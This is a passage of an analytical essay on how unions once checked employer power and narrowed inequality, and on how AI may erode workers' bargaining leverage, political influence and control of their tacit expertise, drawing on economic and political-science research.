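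Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, found the same pattern across the country. The states where unions grew most after 1935 had had more strikes since at least 1914, so workers there probably wanted unions long before they got them. Those earlier strikes generally failed. The demand turned into lasting membership only during the ten years or so from 1935, when the federal government took the unions' side.

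The Second World War then added as much to union membership as the Wagner Act had. Between 1941 and 1945 the share of households with a union member roughly doubled. The National War Labor Board settled disputes in return for the unions' promise not to strike. It commonly required workers who had joined a union at a defense plant to stay in it until the contract ended. This rule used compulsion to deal with the free-rider problem, much as Olson would have predicted.

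### What unions did to inequality

A union's effect on incomes is a better measure of its power than its membership, because a union can exist without taking much from an employer. Before 1973 the government's main labor survey had no question about union membership. Farber and colleagues filled the gap with more than 500 opinion surveys from 1936 to 1986, mostly by Gallup, containing about 980,000 responses. Gallup's early interviewers interviewed too many prosperous people, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the census.

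Union households earned 10 to 20 percent more than similar nonunion households throughout the period. The gain was larger for people with less education and, for most of the period, for nonwhite families. Unions drew in more people from these groups in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s than before or since, so their effect on inequality was greatest in those decades.

The researchers estimated the effect of union membership on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, in three ways. First, they removed the effect of membership from household incomes by giving more weight to nonunion households that resembled union ones. Second, they compared national inequality with national union membership year by year. Third, they compared states over time, allowing for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

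| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–68, due to rising membership | Share of the rise, 1968–2014, due to falling membership |
|---|---|---|
| Household incomes | 24% | 10% |
| National trends | 35% | 21% |
| State comparisons | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The household method leaves out any effect on nonunion pay, such as raises that employers give to keep a union out. The national figures include such effects, but they may also include other changes that happened at the same time, and the researchers treat the figures as an upper limit. On any of these estimates, unions explain a substantial part, but less than half, of the mid-century fall in inequality.

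None of the three methods rules out the possibility that unions grew where incomes were becoming more equal anyway. The researchers therefore looked at two federal policies that affected some states much more than others. They measured each state's exposure to the Wagner Act by the new union members per resident gained through board elections and large recognition strikes between 1935 and 1938, and its exposure to wartime policy by defense contracts per resident between 1940 and 1945. Where these policies raised union membership by 10 percentage points, the share of income going to the richest tenth fell by 6.2 points and the share going to labor rose by 3.3 points. Without Michigan, the state most affected by both policies, the figures were 5.6 and 2.3 points.

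During the Korean War, defense contracts went to largely the same states as in World War II, but the government attached no pro-union conditions, and neither union membership nor inequality changed in step with the spending. This makes it less likely that war production alone had narrowed incomes in the 1940s.

The evidence is weaker for the Wagner Act than for wartime policy. The estimate for the 1935 law alone is consistent with no effect on top incomes. The measure also includes members won through strikes, some of which might have succeeded without the law. The result is therefore better evidence that unions reduced inequality than that the Wagner Act created the unions. Farber and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in applying the result to other periods.

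### Britain and Sweden

British unions needed less help from the state. They had about two million members in 1901, when the country's highest court allowed the Taff Vale Railway to sue a union for losses caused by a strike. The union had to pay £23,000 in damages, and the ruling put every union's funds at risk. Unions responded by putting money and votes behind what became the Labour Party, which won 29 seats in 1906. That year's Trade Disputes Act protected unions from such suits and allowed peaceful picketing, but it did not require employers to bargain. By Freeman's figures, membership grew from 15 percent of workers in 1910 to 23 percent in 1913, then surged again during and just after the First World War, reaching 45 percent in 1920.

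In Sweden, unions and employers settled most of the rules between themselves. The employers' federation accepted the right to organize in 1906, and in return the unions accepted management's right to direct the work. Employers still defeated a general strike in 1909, and the unions lost about half their members. By 1933 they had recovered, and 38 percent of workers were members. In 1938, partly to keep the government from legislating, the national federations of unions and employers signed the Saltsjöbaden agreement, which set procedures for negotiation and limited strikes that would harm the public.

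The Swedish state still helped the unions. The Social Democrats, who were close to them, had led the government for most of the time since 1932. From the mid-1930s the state subsidized unemployment insurance run by unions, which gave workers a personal reason to join. A 1936 law protected the right to organize, though it mattered most to office workers, because manual workers had largely won that right already. Sweden comes nearest to a self-generated check. Britain's unions were also partly self-generated, but they needed Parliament to keep what they had built.

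Swedish employers also had less to lose by signing. When one agreement covers a whole industry, no firm pays more than its domestic rivals, which removes the main reason employers resist unions in Freeman's model. American unions usually had to organize one company or plant at a time.

### Where the law gave no protection

The Wagner Act excluded domestic workers as well as farm workers. Black workers in the South were heavily concentrated in both occupations, and Southern Democrats, whose votes Roosevelt needed, did not want them to organize. Galbraith argued that farm unions were absent because farmers had no monopoly profit to share, but this does not account for farm workers' exclusion from the Act.

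California's farm workers are a partial test of how much unions depend on legal protection. Led by Cesar Chavez, they struck the state's grape growers in 1965 and won contracts in 1970 after a national boycott, though no law protected their organizing. They lost most of those contracts three years later, when growers signed with a rival union. In 1975 California gave farm workers the right to union elections, and Chavez's union won many of them, but its membership later shrank again. Legal protection was evidently not enough for workers who moved with the harvest and were easy to replace.

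Congress cut back the Wagner Act's protections in 1947. Barbash explains in *Unions and Rights in the Space Age* that the Taft-Hartley Act outlawed the closed shop, in which an employer hires only union members, and the secondary boycott, in which a union pressures one firm by targeting another that deals with it. The ban on secondary boycotts stopped strong unions from using their leverage to help weak ones. Chavez could call for boycotts of shops that sold grapes partly because the Wagner Act did not cover farm workers, so the new restrictions did not apply to them either.

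The 1947 law also let states forbid contracts that required workers to join or pay a union. Unions still had to represent everyone in the workplace, so these "right-to-work" laws made free riding easier. Their effect is hard to measure, and Farber and colleagues found no effect on union membership robust enough to use.

Wisconsin withdrew legal support more sharply in 2011, when it ended most collective bargaining for public employees and stopped collecting dues from their pay. The share of all the state's workers who belonged to unions fell from about 14 percent in 2010 to about 8 percent in 2016. American unions therefore depended mainly on the state for their power to check large employers. Workers wanted unions, paid for them and went on strike, but they seldom kept what they won from large employers unless the law protected them.

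### Why membership fell

About a third of American workers belonged to unions in 1945. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), the share was 20.1 percent in 1983 and 10.0 percent in 2025. The 2025 rate was 32.9 percent among public employees and 5.9 percent in the private sector. In Freeman's equation, membership falls when new organizing does not replace the members lost each year. If a union with 30 percent of an industry loses 3 percent of its members a year, it must organize 0.9 percent of the industry's workforce each year to keep that share.

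Automation and trade increased the losses. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker found that American steel companies cut about three-quarters of their jobs between 1962 and 2005 but shipped roughly as much steel in 2005 as in 1962. Much of the production moved to minimills, smaller plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces, and many of these plants never had a union. Imports also hurt the older mills, but with shipments roughly unchanged, higher output per worker must account for most of the lost jobs.

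Trade did more damage in other kinds of manufacturing. After Galbraith died in 2006, IDEAs, a network of development economists, published an article describing how large discount stores such as Walmart searched the world for the lowest price and told American suppliers to match it. The suppliers could cut pay or move production abroad. In this case chain stores, which Galbraith had counted as a countervailing power, were weakening unions, which he had also counted as one.

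Neither automation nor trade explains why unions failed to organize the growing industries. Restaurants cannot move abroad, and they still employ millions of people, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts union membership in food services and drinking places at 1.8 percent. Employer resistance is a better explanation there, and the law made resistance cheap. An employer who illegally dismisses an organizer usually owes back pay, minus the worker's earnings elsewhere, but no fine. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell, studied union elections held between 1999 and 2003 and found that employers dismissed workers in 34 percent of the campaigns. Her evidence came partly from union organizers, who may have reported more dismissals than employers would admit.

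Canada has similar technology to the United States and is at least as exposed to trade, but about 15 percent of its private-sector employees are unionized, more than twice the American rate. Some Canadian provinces recognize a union once enough workers have signed cards, and others hold a vote within days, which gives employers less time to campaign against the union. The gap suggests that labor law and employer resistance account for much of the American decline, although Canada's private-sector unions have been shrinking too.

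These causes also reinforce one another. In Zickuhr's interview *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, the MIT economist blames the loss of shared prosperity since about 1980 on two changes, a turn toward automation that did less for workers and a decline in workers' power. A weak union has little say in which machines a firm buys or whether it retrains people to use them. As a counterexample, Acemoglu cites the West Coast dockworkers' union, which accepted shipping containers and won a reorganization of the work that raised wages. The dockworkers could make that bargain because employers still needed them to unload the ships. Some unions now hope to repeat that outcome with AI.

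## What happens to workers' leverage when AI can replace them

AI threatens the kind of leverage the West Coast dockworkers had, because an employer that can use AI to do the work loses less when its workers strike.

### A better fallback for the employer

Suppose an employer and its workers can produce a surplus of 100 together. Without a deal, the workers would get 30 and the employer would get 20. They split the remaining 50 evenly, so the workers receive 55. The employer then buys an AI system that could do much of the work, which raises what it would get without a deal to 60. Only 10 now remains to split, so the workers receive 35. They have lost 20 even though they still have their jobs and work as well as before.

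If rival employers buy the same system, the workers will also find it harder to get jobs elsewhere. If this lowers their own fallback to 20, they receive 30. Once the workers' and the employer's fallbacks add up to more than 100, the employer is better off letting them go.

AI may also make the workers more productive, which works in their favor. Rearranging the bargaining formula gives:

x = (1 − b)d + b(S − e)

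Here S − e is the gap between what the employer and the workers produce together and what the employer could get alone. If AI raises S from 100 to 160 and e from 20 to 60, the gap grows from 80 to 100, and the workers receive 65 instead of 55. So if the workers' fallback doesn't change, they gain when AI raises joint output by more than it raises what the employer could get alone.

People who do a step that AI cannot do may gain a great deal. At an insurance company, for example, AI might handle everything except the final approval of claims, which the law reserves for licensed staff. If those staff walk out, payments stop. The employer's fallback stays at 20 while the surplus rises to 160, and the staff receive 85. But only the people who do the remaining step have this leverage, and their high pay gives the company a reason to automate that step next or to lobby for a change in the law.

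Telephone companies had a milder version of this advantage in August 1983, when about 675,000 workers struck the Bell System for three weeks. Automatic switches kept connecting direct-dialed calls while managers filled in elsewhere, so customers mainly noticed slow repairs and long waits for an operator. The unions still won raises, so automation weakened the strike but didn't make it useless.

### Why strikes reach AI firms only indirectly

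Most of the people AI could replace work for the firms that buy it. A strike by bank clerks costs the bank money, but the AI firm loses nothing unless the bank later buys less AI. The bank may well buy more during the strike. AI firms' own staff are the exception, because they can withhold work from those firms directly.

American law also blocks much of the indirect route. It has banned secondary boycotts since 1947 and, since 1959, most agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with someone else. In 1967 the Supreme Court allowed clauses that protect union members' own work, in a case about carpenters who refused to hang doors that a factory had already fitted. A union can therefore bargain to keep AI away from its members' jobs, but an employer's promise to drop an AI supplier because of its military contracts would probably be illegal.

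Hollywood's screenwriters won the best-known limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under their contract, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not require writers to use it and had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. The actors, who struck the same year, won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Both contracts ran for about three years, so the unions had to bargain over AI again in 2026, when the studios had much better models to fall back on.

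Video game performers went further in the contract they ratified in 2025. During a strike, it lets them suspend their consent for companies to create new material with their digital replicas. Without that clause, a company could keep generating a performer's voice while the performer was on strike. The clause makes it harder for employers to hold out during a strike, so it protects the union's ability to win other demands later.

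Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their contract raises wages by about 62 percent over six years. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but lets ports bring in partly automated equipment with job protections. The contract runs until September 2030, so the dockworkers won't have to defend those terms against better machines until then.

In each case, employers accepted limits they had resisted, which is evidence for Galbraith's theory. But these unions were strong before modern AI, and they negotiated while AI was still a poor substitute for most of their members. Few other private-sector workers have a union that could demand such terms. The contracts also bind only studios, game companies and port employers, so AI firms can still sell the same systems to everyone else.

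### Jobs and wages so far

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that AI seemed to be affecting young workers first. They used American payroll records to track employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Technology companies were also cutting back in those years after a hiring boom, so the researchers tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same firm.

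Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weaker evidence. In 2025 American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted. Employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses people whom companies never hire.

Slower hiring is also harder for workers to resist than layoffs. People who were never hired can't strike, and those already employed may not see a reason to. A union can lose much of its membership this way without a dispute.

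Replacing workers does not necessarily lower the pay of those who remain. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows how wages can rise while labor's share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labor's share. If output per worker is $100,000 and labor's share is 60 percent, the average wage is $60,000. If automation raises output per worker to $130,000 but cuts labor's share to 50 percent, the average wage rises to $65,000.

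Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower labor share of income would have raised average wages in the United States and 11 other rich countries. They attribute about 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labor's share. Their American data end before current AI systems appeared, and average wages can rise even as many workers become worse off.

Their argument also assumes competitive markets. They expect wages to fall too if labor's share of income falls because firms are using market power. Their optimism is therefore least reliable in the situation that matters here, where a few AI firms might be able to charge customers monopoly prices. Even if wages rose, that would not restore workers' leverage over those firms.

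Workers may lose leverage just by expecting AI to replace them. For *What is Work For?*, a study supported by Google DeepMind, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Respondents said what guaranteed income, as a share of their current pay, would persuade them to leave their jobs. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their work would accept less, by 2 to 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Jacobs cautions that pessimistic people might both expect automation and accept less. The survey also did not measure actual wage bargaining. Still, workers who expect their employer to need them less have a reason to lower their demands.

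### Why elites gave people the vote

People can also limit a powerful firm as citizens, by electing a government that will regulate or tax it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites feared a revolution and gave the vote to poor people, who would then tax them, because poor people would believe no other promise of future help. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927.

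In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor are organized enough to overthrow the rich only in some years, and a revolution would destroy part of the country's wealth. When revolution threatens, the rich can offer either money or the vote. The poor know that the rich will stop paying when the danger passes, whereas the vote is permanent and lets the poor set taxes in quiet years as well.

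Suppose redistribution is worth 1 a year to a poor person, who values each year's payment at 90 percent of the one before. Permanent redistribution is then worth 10. If revolution threatens in only one year out of ten, on average, an offer from the rich to pay only in dangerous years is worth 1.9, including the current year's payment. A poor person who expects to gain 5 from a revolution would reject that offer, so the rich must extend the vote to the poor. If revolution threatens in eight years out of ten, the same offer is worth 8.2, and the payments are enough to prevent revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

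Acemoglu and Robinson's account has some support beyond the countries they discuss. Aidt's *Workers of the world, unite!* uses revolutionary events in neighboring countries to estimate how threatened European elites felt between 1820 and 1938. The pattern of voting reforms fits the theory, though some evidence suggests that war also led to reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class contributed too, especially when women got the vote.

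They also avoid the free-rider problem by assuming that successful revolutionaries can deny the rewards to people who didn't take part. Olson's argument suggests this would be difficult. If people rarely manage to revolt together, elites have less to fear than the model implies.

Unlike a strike, a revolt does not require its participants to have jobs. Automation weakens the threat of revolt mainly if it lets a government watch and suppress a crowd without relying on soldiers and police who might refuse. The model also assumes that elites can never take the vote back, so it is better at explaining how people gained political power than at predicting whether they will keep it.

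### Two arguments that people will lose political power

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies will stop investing in people once they no longer need people's work. Their argument has three main premises. The first is that AI, and later robots, will do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. The second is that governments and companies look after people mainly because people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten their hold on power. The third is that the income from AI will go to a small number of firms, investors and governments.

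If all three are true, schools, roads and reliable courts will earn less for a government than they do now. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, their wishes would not give the government a financial reason to pay for schools. A country that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind one that did not.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their largest customers supplied a similar share, they would take that as a sign that the curse had begun. This makes their claim easier to check than most forecasts about AI, although Norway shows that a government can get this much of its revenue from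 one source without the harm they predict.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to take power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition drives the change, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not.

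Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of leverage to make the next more likely. A company that replaces its workers has more money to lobby against rules on AI. If the government then supports the unemployed, they come to depend on a government that depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that redistribution alone would solve the problem, since it shifts the burden from the economy to the state. They list unions among the groups that would lose leverage. At the extreme, they think people could become unable to secure even food and shelter.

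Both arguments are strongest in explaining incentives, but they do not establish how quickly AI will replace people or whether voters will react in time. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a labor share of about 60 percent as evidence that the economy has long relied on human work. That share could fall a long way before governments had no financial reason to care about workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people who still had leverage more time to use it.

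### What oil states show

A rentier state funds itself with income from a resource instead of taxes on its people's work. Both *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* use such states as evidence of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' money. The comparison is useful because researchers have spent decades studying how oil affects democracy, but their findings support only part of the argument.

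The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, even after Ross allowed for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. The effect extended beyond the Middle East, though it shrank by about 60 percent when Ross allowed for whatever else made the Arabian Peninsula different.

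Ross also tested why oil might have this effect. Taking account of taxes reduced the estimated effect by 17 percent. It should have removed the effect completely if oil worked only by freeing governments from taxing their people. Government spending accounted for about 7 percent and military spending for about 6 percent when Ross tested each separately. Taxes also made a difference to democracy only in the short term. These rough tests suggest that the link between taxes and political rights, which *The Intelligence Curse* relies on heavily, explains a modest part of oil's effect.

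Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this idea in 2011, when they found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They compared each country with its own past between 1800 and 2006, because some older cause might have made a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who got the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. During the 1970s, governments took over the industry and began to collect the profit themselves.

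This matters for AI because private companies now collect most of the income from it. If that continues, the closer comparison is with oil before 1970, when the companies were powerful but oil had no clear effect on democracy. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, describes a different danger, that governments could lose taxes on wages while AI firms move their profits to low-tax countries. Such governments would be poor but would still need their citizens' money, whereas the intelligence curse requires governments to tax AI successfully and then neglect the people who no longer pay taxes.

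*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a democracy index had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy increased, as the theory predicts. But the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

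Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and political freedom. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major oil producers. The evidence that oil has helped existing dictatorships since 1980 is fairly good, but it is not strong enough to treat the resource curse as a law of politics.

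Even among dictatorships, oil has led to very different lives for ordinary people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers think they face. Their explanation supports the view that people need some leverage, but that leverage does not have to come from their work.

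### Whether votes can replace the leverage of work

Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. It put much of the income into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good government spared Norway the resource curse, but think few countries could follow its example.

Norway is less unusual compared with other established democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark examined 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. They tested separately whether resource income keeps a dictatorship from becoming democratic and whether it destroys a democracy, two questions that earlier researchers had often combined. Greater dependence on resources made dictatorships more likely to last but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. They give Canada, Britain and the United States as further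 examples of countries where citizens could already hold leaders to account when large oil revenues arrived.

This is the best historical evidence against the intelligence curse, because the countries with the leading AI firms include established democracies. But some other analyses find that oil has destabilized democracies since 1980. Oil also never replaced most of a country's workforce, and oil-rich governments still needed human soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about AI replacing workers, soldiers and officials all at once, which has no precedent.

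Retired people show that a large minority can keep political power without working. They can't strike, and most pay less tax than they did when they worked, but their votes count the same as anyone else's. Democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, and politicians who try to cut these benefits usually lose votes. But pensioners also have working children, who expect the same benefits one day and whose taxes fund much of the spending. It would be harder for a whole population to keep power without working.

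Voters also have to direct their anger at something a government could change. Jacobs notes that earlier waves of automation increased support for right-wing populist parties, many of which did not favor more generous benefits. In the 2026 survey, people who valued their jobs for purpose, company or status reacted especially strongly when they expected AI to damage their industry, and became more likely to think the political system was rigged. People who feel that way might vote for strict control of AI firms, or for a party that weakens the agencies that would enforce it.

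In research covering many countries, Daron Acemoglu and several colleagues found that people supported democracy more if they had lived under successful democracies, where success included economic growth, peace and good public services. If AI leaves many workers worse off, their support for democracy could therefore fall, weakening the institutions they would need to respond.

Acemoglu, David Autor and the economist Simon Johnson want governments to act before that happens. In 2023 and again in 2026, they called for policies that steer AI toward helping workers do more, including new tasks. Their 2023 proposals included taxing labor and equipment more equally, so that the tax system no longer favors machines, giving workers more say over new technology, and publicly funding research on tools that complement human skills. In the bargaining formula, such tools raise the surplus by more than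 they raise the employer's fallback, so employers still have a reason to bargain with workers.

The state would have to create or enable most of these checks, and AI firms that profit from replacing workers have reason to oppose them. Workers have the best chance of winning them while employers still need their labor and politicians still need the taxes they pay. The same is true of union contracts, because a union that waits until AI can do its members' jobs will have much less to offer in return for protection.

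## How AI absorbs the expertise that gave people bargaining power

Some workers are hard to replace because they know things that their employer does not. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it, and a good account manager can tell which customers mean it when they threaten to leave. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains that an owner cannot simply take such knowledge because it is part of a person, and newcomers learn it by working closely with someone who has it. An employer therefore has to "rent" the expertise, as Cullen, Li and Li put it in *Labor as Capital* (2025), by continuing to employ the expert.

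An expert who can quit and take the know-how with them has bargaining power because the employer is left with a poor fallback. This leverage comes almost entirely from the expert, who needs no union or protective law to have it.

Employers have tried before to reduce their dependence on workers' expertise. Around 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor timed laborers and machinists so that managers could turn their work into written instructions. His method worked best on tasks that someone could describe step by step. AI systems can learn from recordings of good work even when nobody can state the rule behind it, which gives employers access to much more expertise.

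### Who should own the café

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know their local circumstances. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how much of his argument still holds if AI can collect that knowledge.

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as two café managers and the company that franchises the cafés. Each café has a physical asset, the shop and its ovens, and an information asset, what the manager knows about the neighborhood. The shop produces nothing without that knowledge. The parties first decide who will own the shops. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what local people like to eat. Finally, they divide what they have produced. Each party's share is what it adds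 by joining, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined. This rule favors a party who could do well without the others. Owning the shop puts a manager in that position, and so gives the manager more reason to make the effort.

In the first case, knowledge cannot be transferred. A headquarters that owns both shops but has only one manager working with it can use only that manager's shop, because it lacks the knowledge to run the other. Owning the shops gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, while the managers lose their fallback and make less effort. Local ownership therefore yields more in total, as Hayek would have expected.

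Now suppose that AI records what the managers know, so that headquarters can own the knowledge along with the shops. Two quantities decide the outcome. The coordination gain, λ, is the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both shops together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the value of that effort when the manager works alone, as a share of its value when the manager works with headquarters. Central ownership yields more in total if:

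λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose that some extra effort by a manager is worth $60 when the manager and headquarters run one shop, and that α = 0.2, so the same effort is worth $12 to a manager working alone. The rule for dividing the proceeds gives the manager a sixth of the first figure and half of the second. A manager who owns the shop gets $10 + $6 = $16. If headquarters owns both shops, the $6 disappears and the $10 becomes $10 × λ. The two arrangements give the manager the same incentive at λ = 1.6, which is 1 + 3 × 0.2. At λ = 2, the manager gets $20 under central ownership and works harder than an owner would. (Managers also receive a third of what their effort adds when all three parties work together, but that is the same in both cases.)

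The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At λ = 1.3 the manager would get only $13 under central ownership, but headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the shops. If its investment matters enough, central ownership can still be the better arrangement.

Headquarters must also be able to process everything it knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar shops, of which headquarters can handle only K at a time:

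λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten shops and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle five of them needs a coordination gain of about 2.5. If AI lets it handle all ten, a gain of about 1.25 is enough.

These results concern total output, which can rise without the managers getting more. In the model, the parties choose the owner together, so the managers could insist on compensation before giving up their shops. But a company that already owns its shops and records its managers' work does not need to offer any.

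### Early evidence and a reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find support for their model mostly in retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers began to decide what each store would stock. Single-location businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007.

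All of this happened before modern AI, and cheaper transport and bulk buying also favored the chains. The evidence shows that information technology can take decisions away from local managers, but it does not measure AI's additional effect. Centralization also helped Walmart bargain with its suppliers, because the managers who dealt with manufacturers could see what every store sold.

The economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralize power but thinks it could equally decentralize it. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work follows a manual. A restaurant owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. In one experiment he cites, individuals with AI did as well on an innovation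 task as teams without it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for this possibility, but they expect central ownership to prevail where the shops depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore partly about which industries gain a lot from coordination, and nobody has yet measured that across the economy.

Goldfarb's argument also depends on AI being widely available. The restaurant owner who leaves the franchise relies on an AI firm for the expertise that headquarters used to supply. Goldfarb expects competition among several AI models, and perhaps open ones, to limit the developers' power. Without that competition, the AI firm would have the kind of power over the owner that headquarters once had.

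### The experts' dilemma

Experts often help train the AI that weakens their bargaining position. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that whenever experts correct an AI system's mistakes or score its answers, they produce the data it needs to handle similar cases without them. Experts as a group would be better off withholding this help, but each one gains by selling it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "experts' dilemma".

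Olson's free-rider problem can arise again when specialists sell their corrections to an AI firm. Suppose a firm offers 100 specialists $50,000 each. Each specialist's corrections improve the AI slightly and reduce the future earnings of every specialist in the group by $2,000. Accepting therefore leaves a specialist $48,000 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all of them accept, each receives $50,000 and loses $200,000 in future earnings.

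American law makes it risky for self-employed people to join a refusal organized by a professional body. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that independent defense lawyers in Washington had fixed prices illegally when they refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Employees who act through a union have more protection.

Catalini and colleagues derive the dilemma from assumptions and do not measure it, but experiments show how willing people are to hand over their expertise. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals carry out a simulated task from their own line of work, such as responding to an employee's complaint about a manager. Software extracted their know-how, and the researchers asked the professionals whether they would let an organization reuse it. Of those told that AI systems would use it, 23 out of 30 agreed, compared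 with 30 out of 31 of those told that human professionals would.

Cullen and colleagues showed some workers on a survey platform a video explaining that records of people's work can train AI to replace them. In the 2026 version, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes, 41 percent of these workers refused $10 for the use of their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of a group whose video left out AI training. Knowing the risk made people more reluctant, but most still took the money, as the dilemma predicts. Survey answers are a modest form of expertise, however, and a surgeon or an engineer might hold out for longer.

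Cullen and colleagues also model how ownership of work records would affect bargaining. Suppose two workers have the same know-how, and an AI system trained on either one's records is worth 40 to their employer. If each worker owns their own records, the employer needs to buy from only one of them, so competition between them pushes the price close to zero. If they own the records jointly, the employer has to deal with both or get nothing, and an even split with the employer would give the pair 20. About 70 percent of the workers who had seen the AI-training video supported individual ownership, although in the model it could leave them worse off than having no AI at all. Cullen and colleagues assume that workers who own records jointly have no internal conflicts, which is optimistic for a group with both stars and beginners.

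### What the employer keeps and what the AI firm keeps

Workers can also hand over expertise without selling anything. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "expertise capture" for the movement of workers' judgment into AI systems that an organization controls. In the paper's example, a customer-support worker replaces an AI system's unsuitable reply to a customer in hardship with one that grants an exception. The system logs the correction, and a quality team saves it as a model answer for similar cases. The company then trains its assistant on both replies and later transfers what that assistant learned to a newer one.

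The company can find and delete a worker's correction before training a model on it. After that, the model contains no separate item to remove. A rule requiring logs to be deleted after 90 days does not remove what a model learned from them in the second week. A worker who leaves keeps the skill but loses the prompts, examples and notes stored in the assistant, which the company can still use. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how this can happen but do not measure how often it does.

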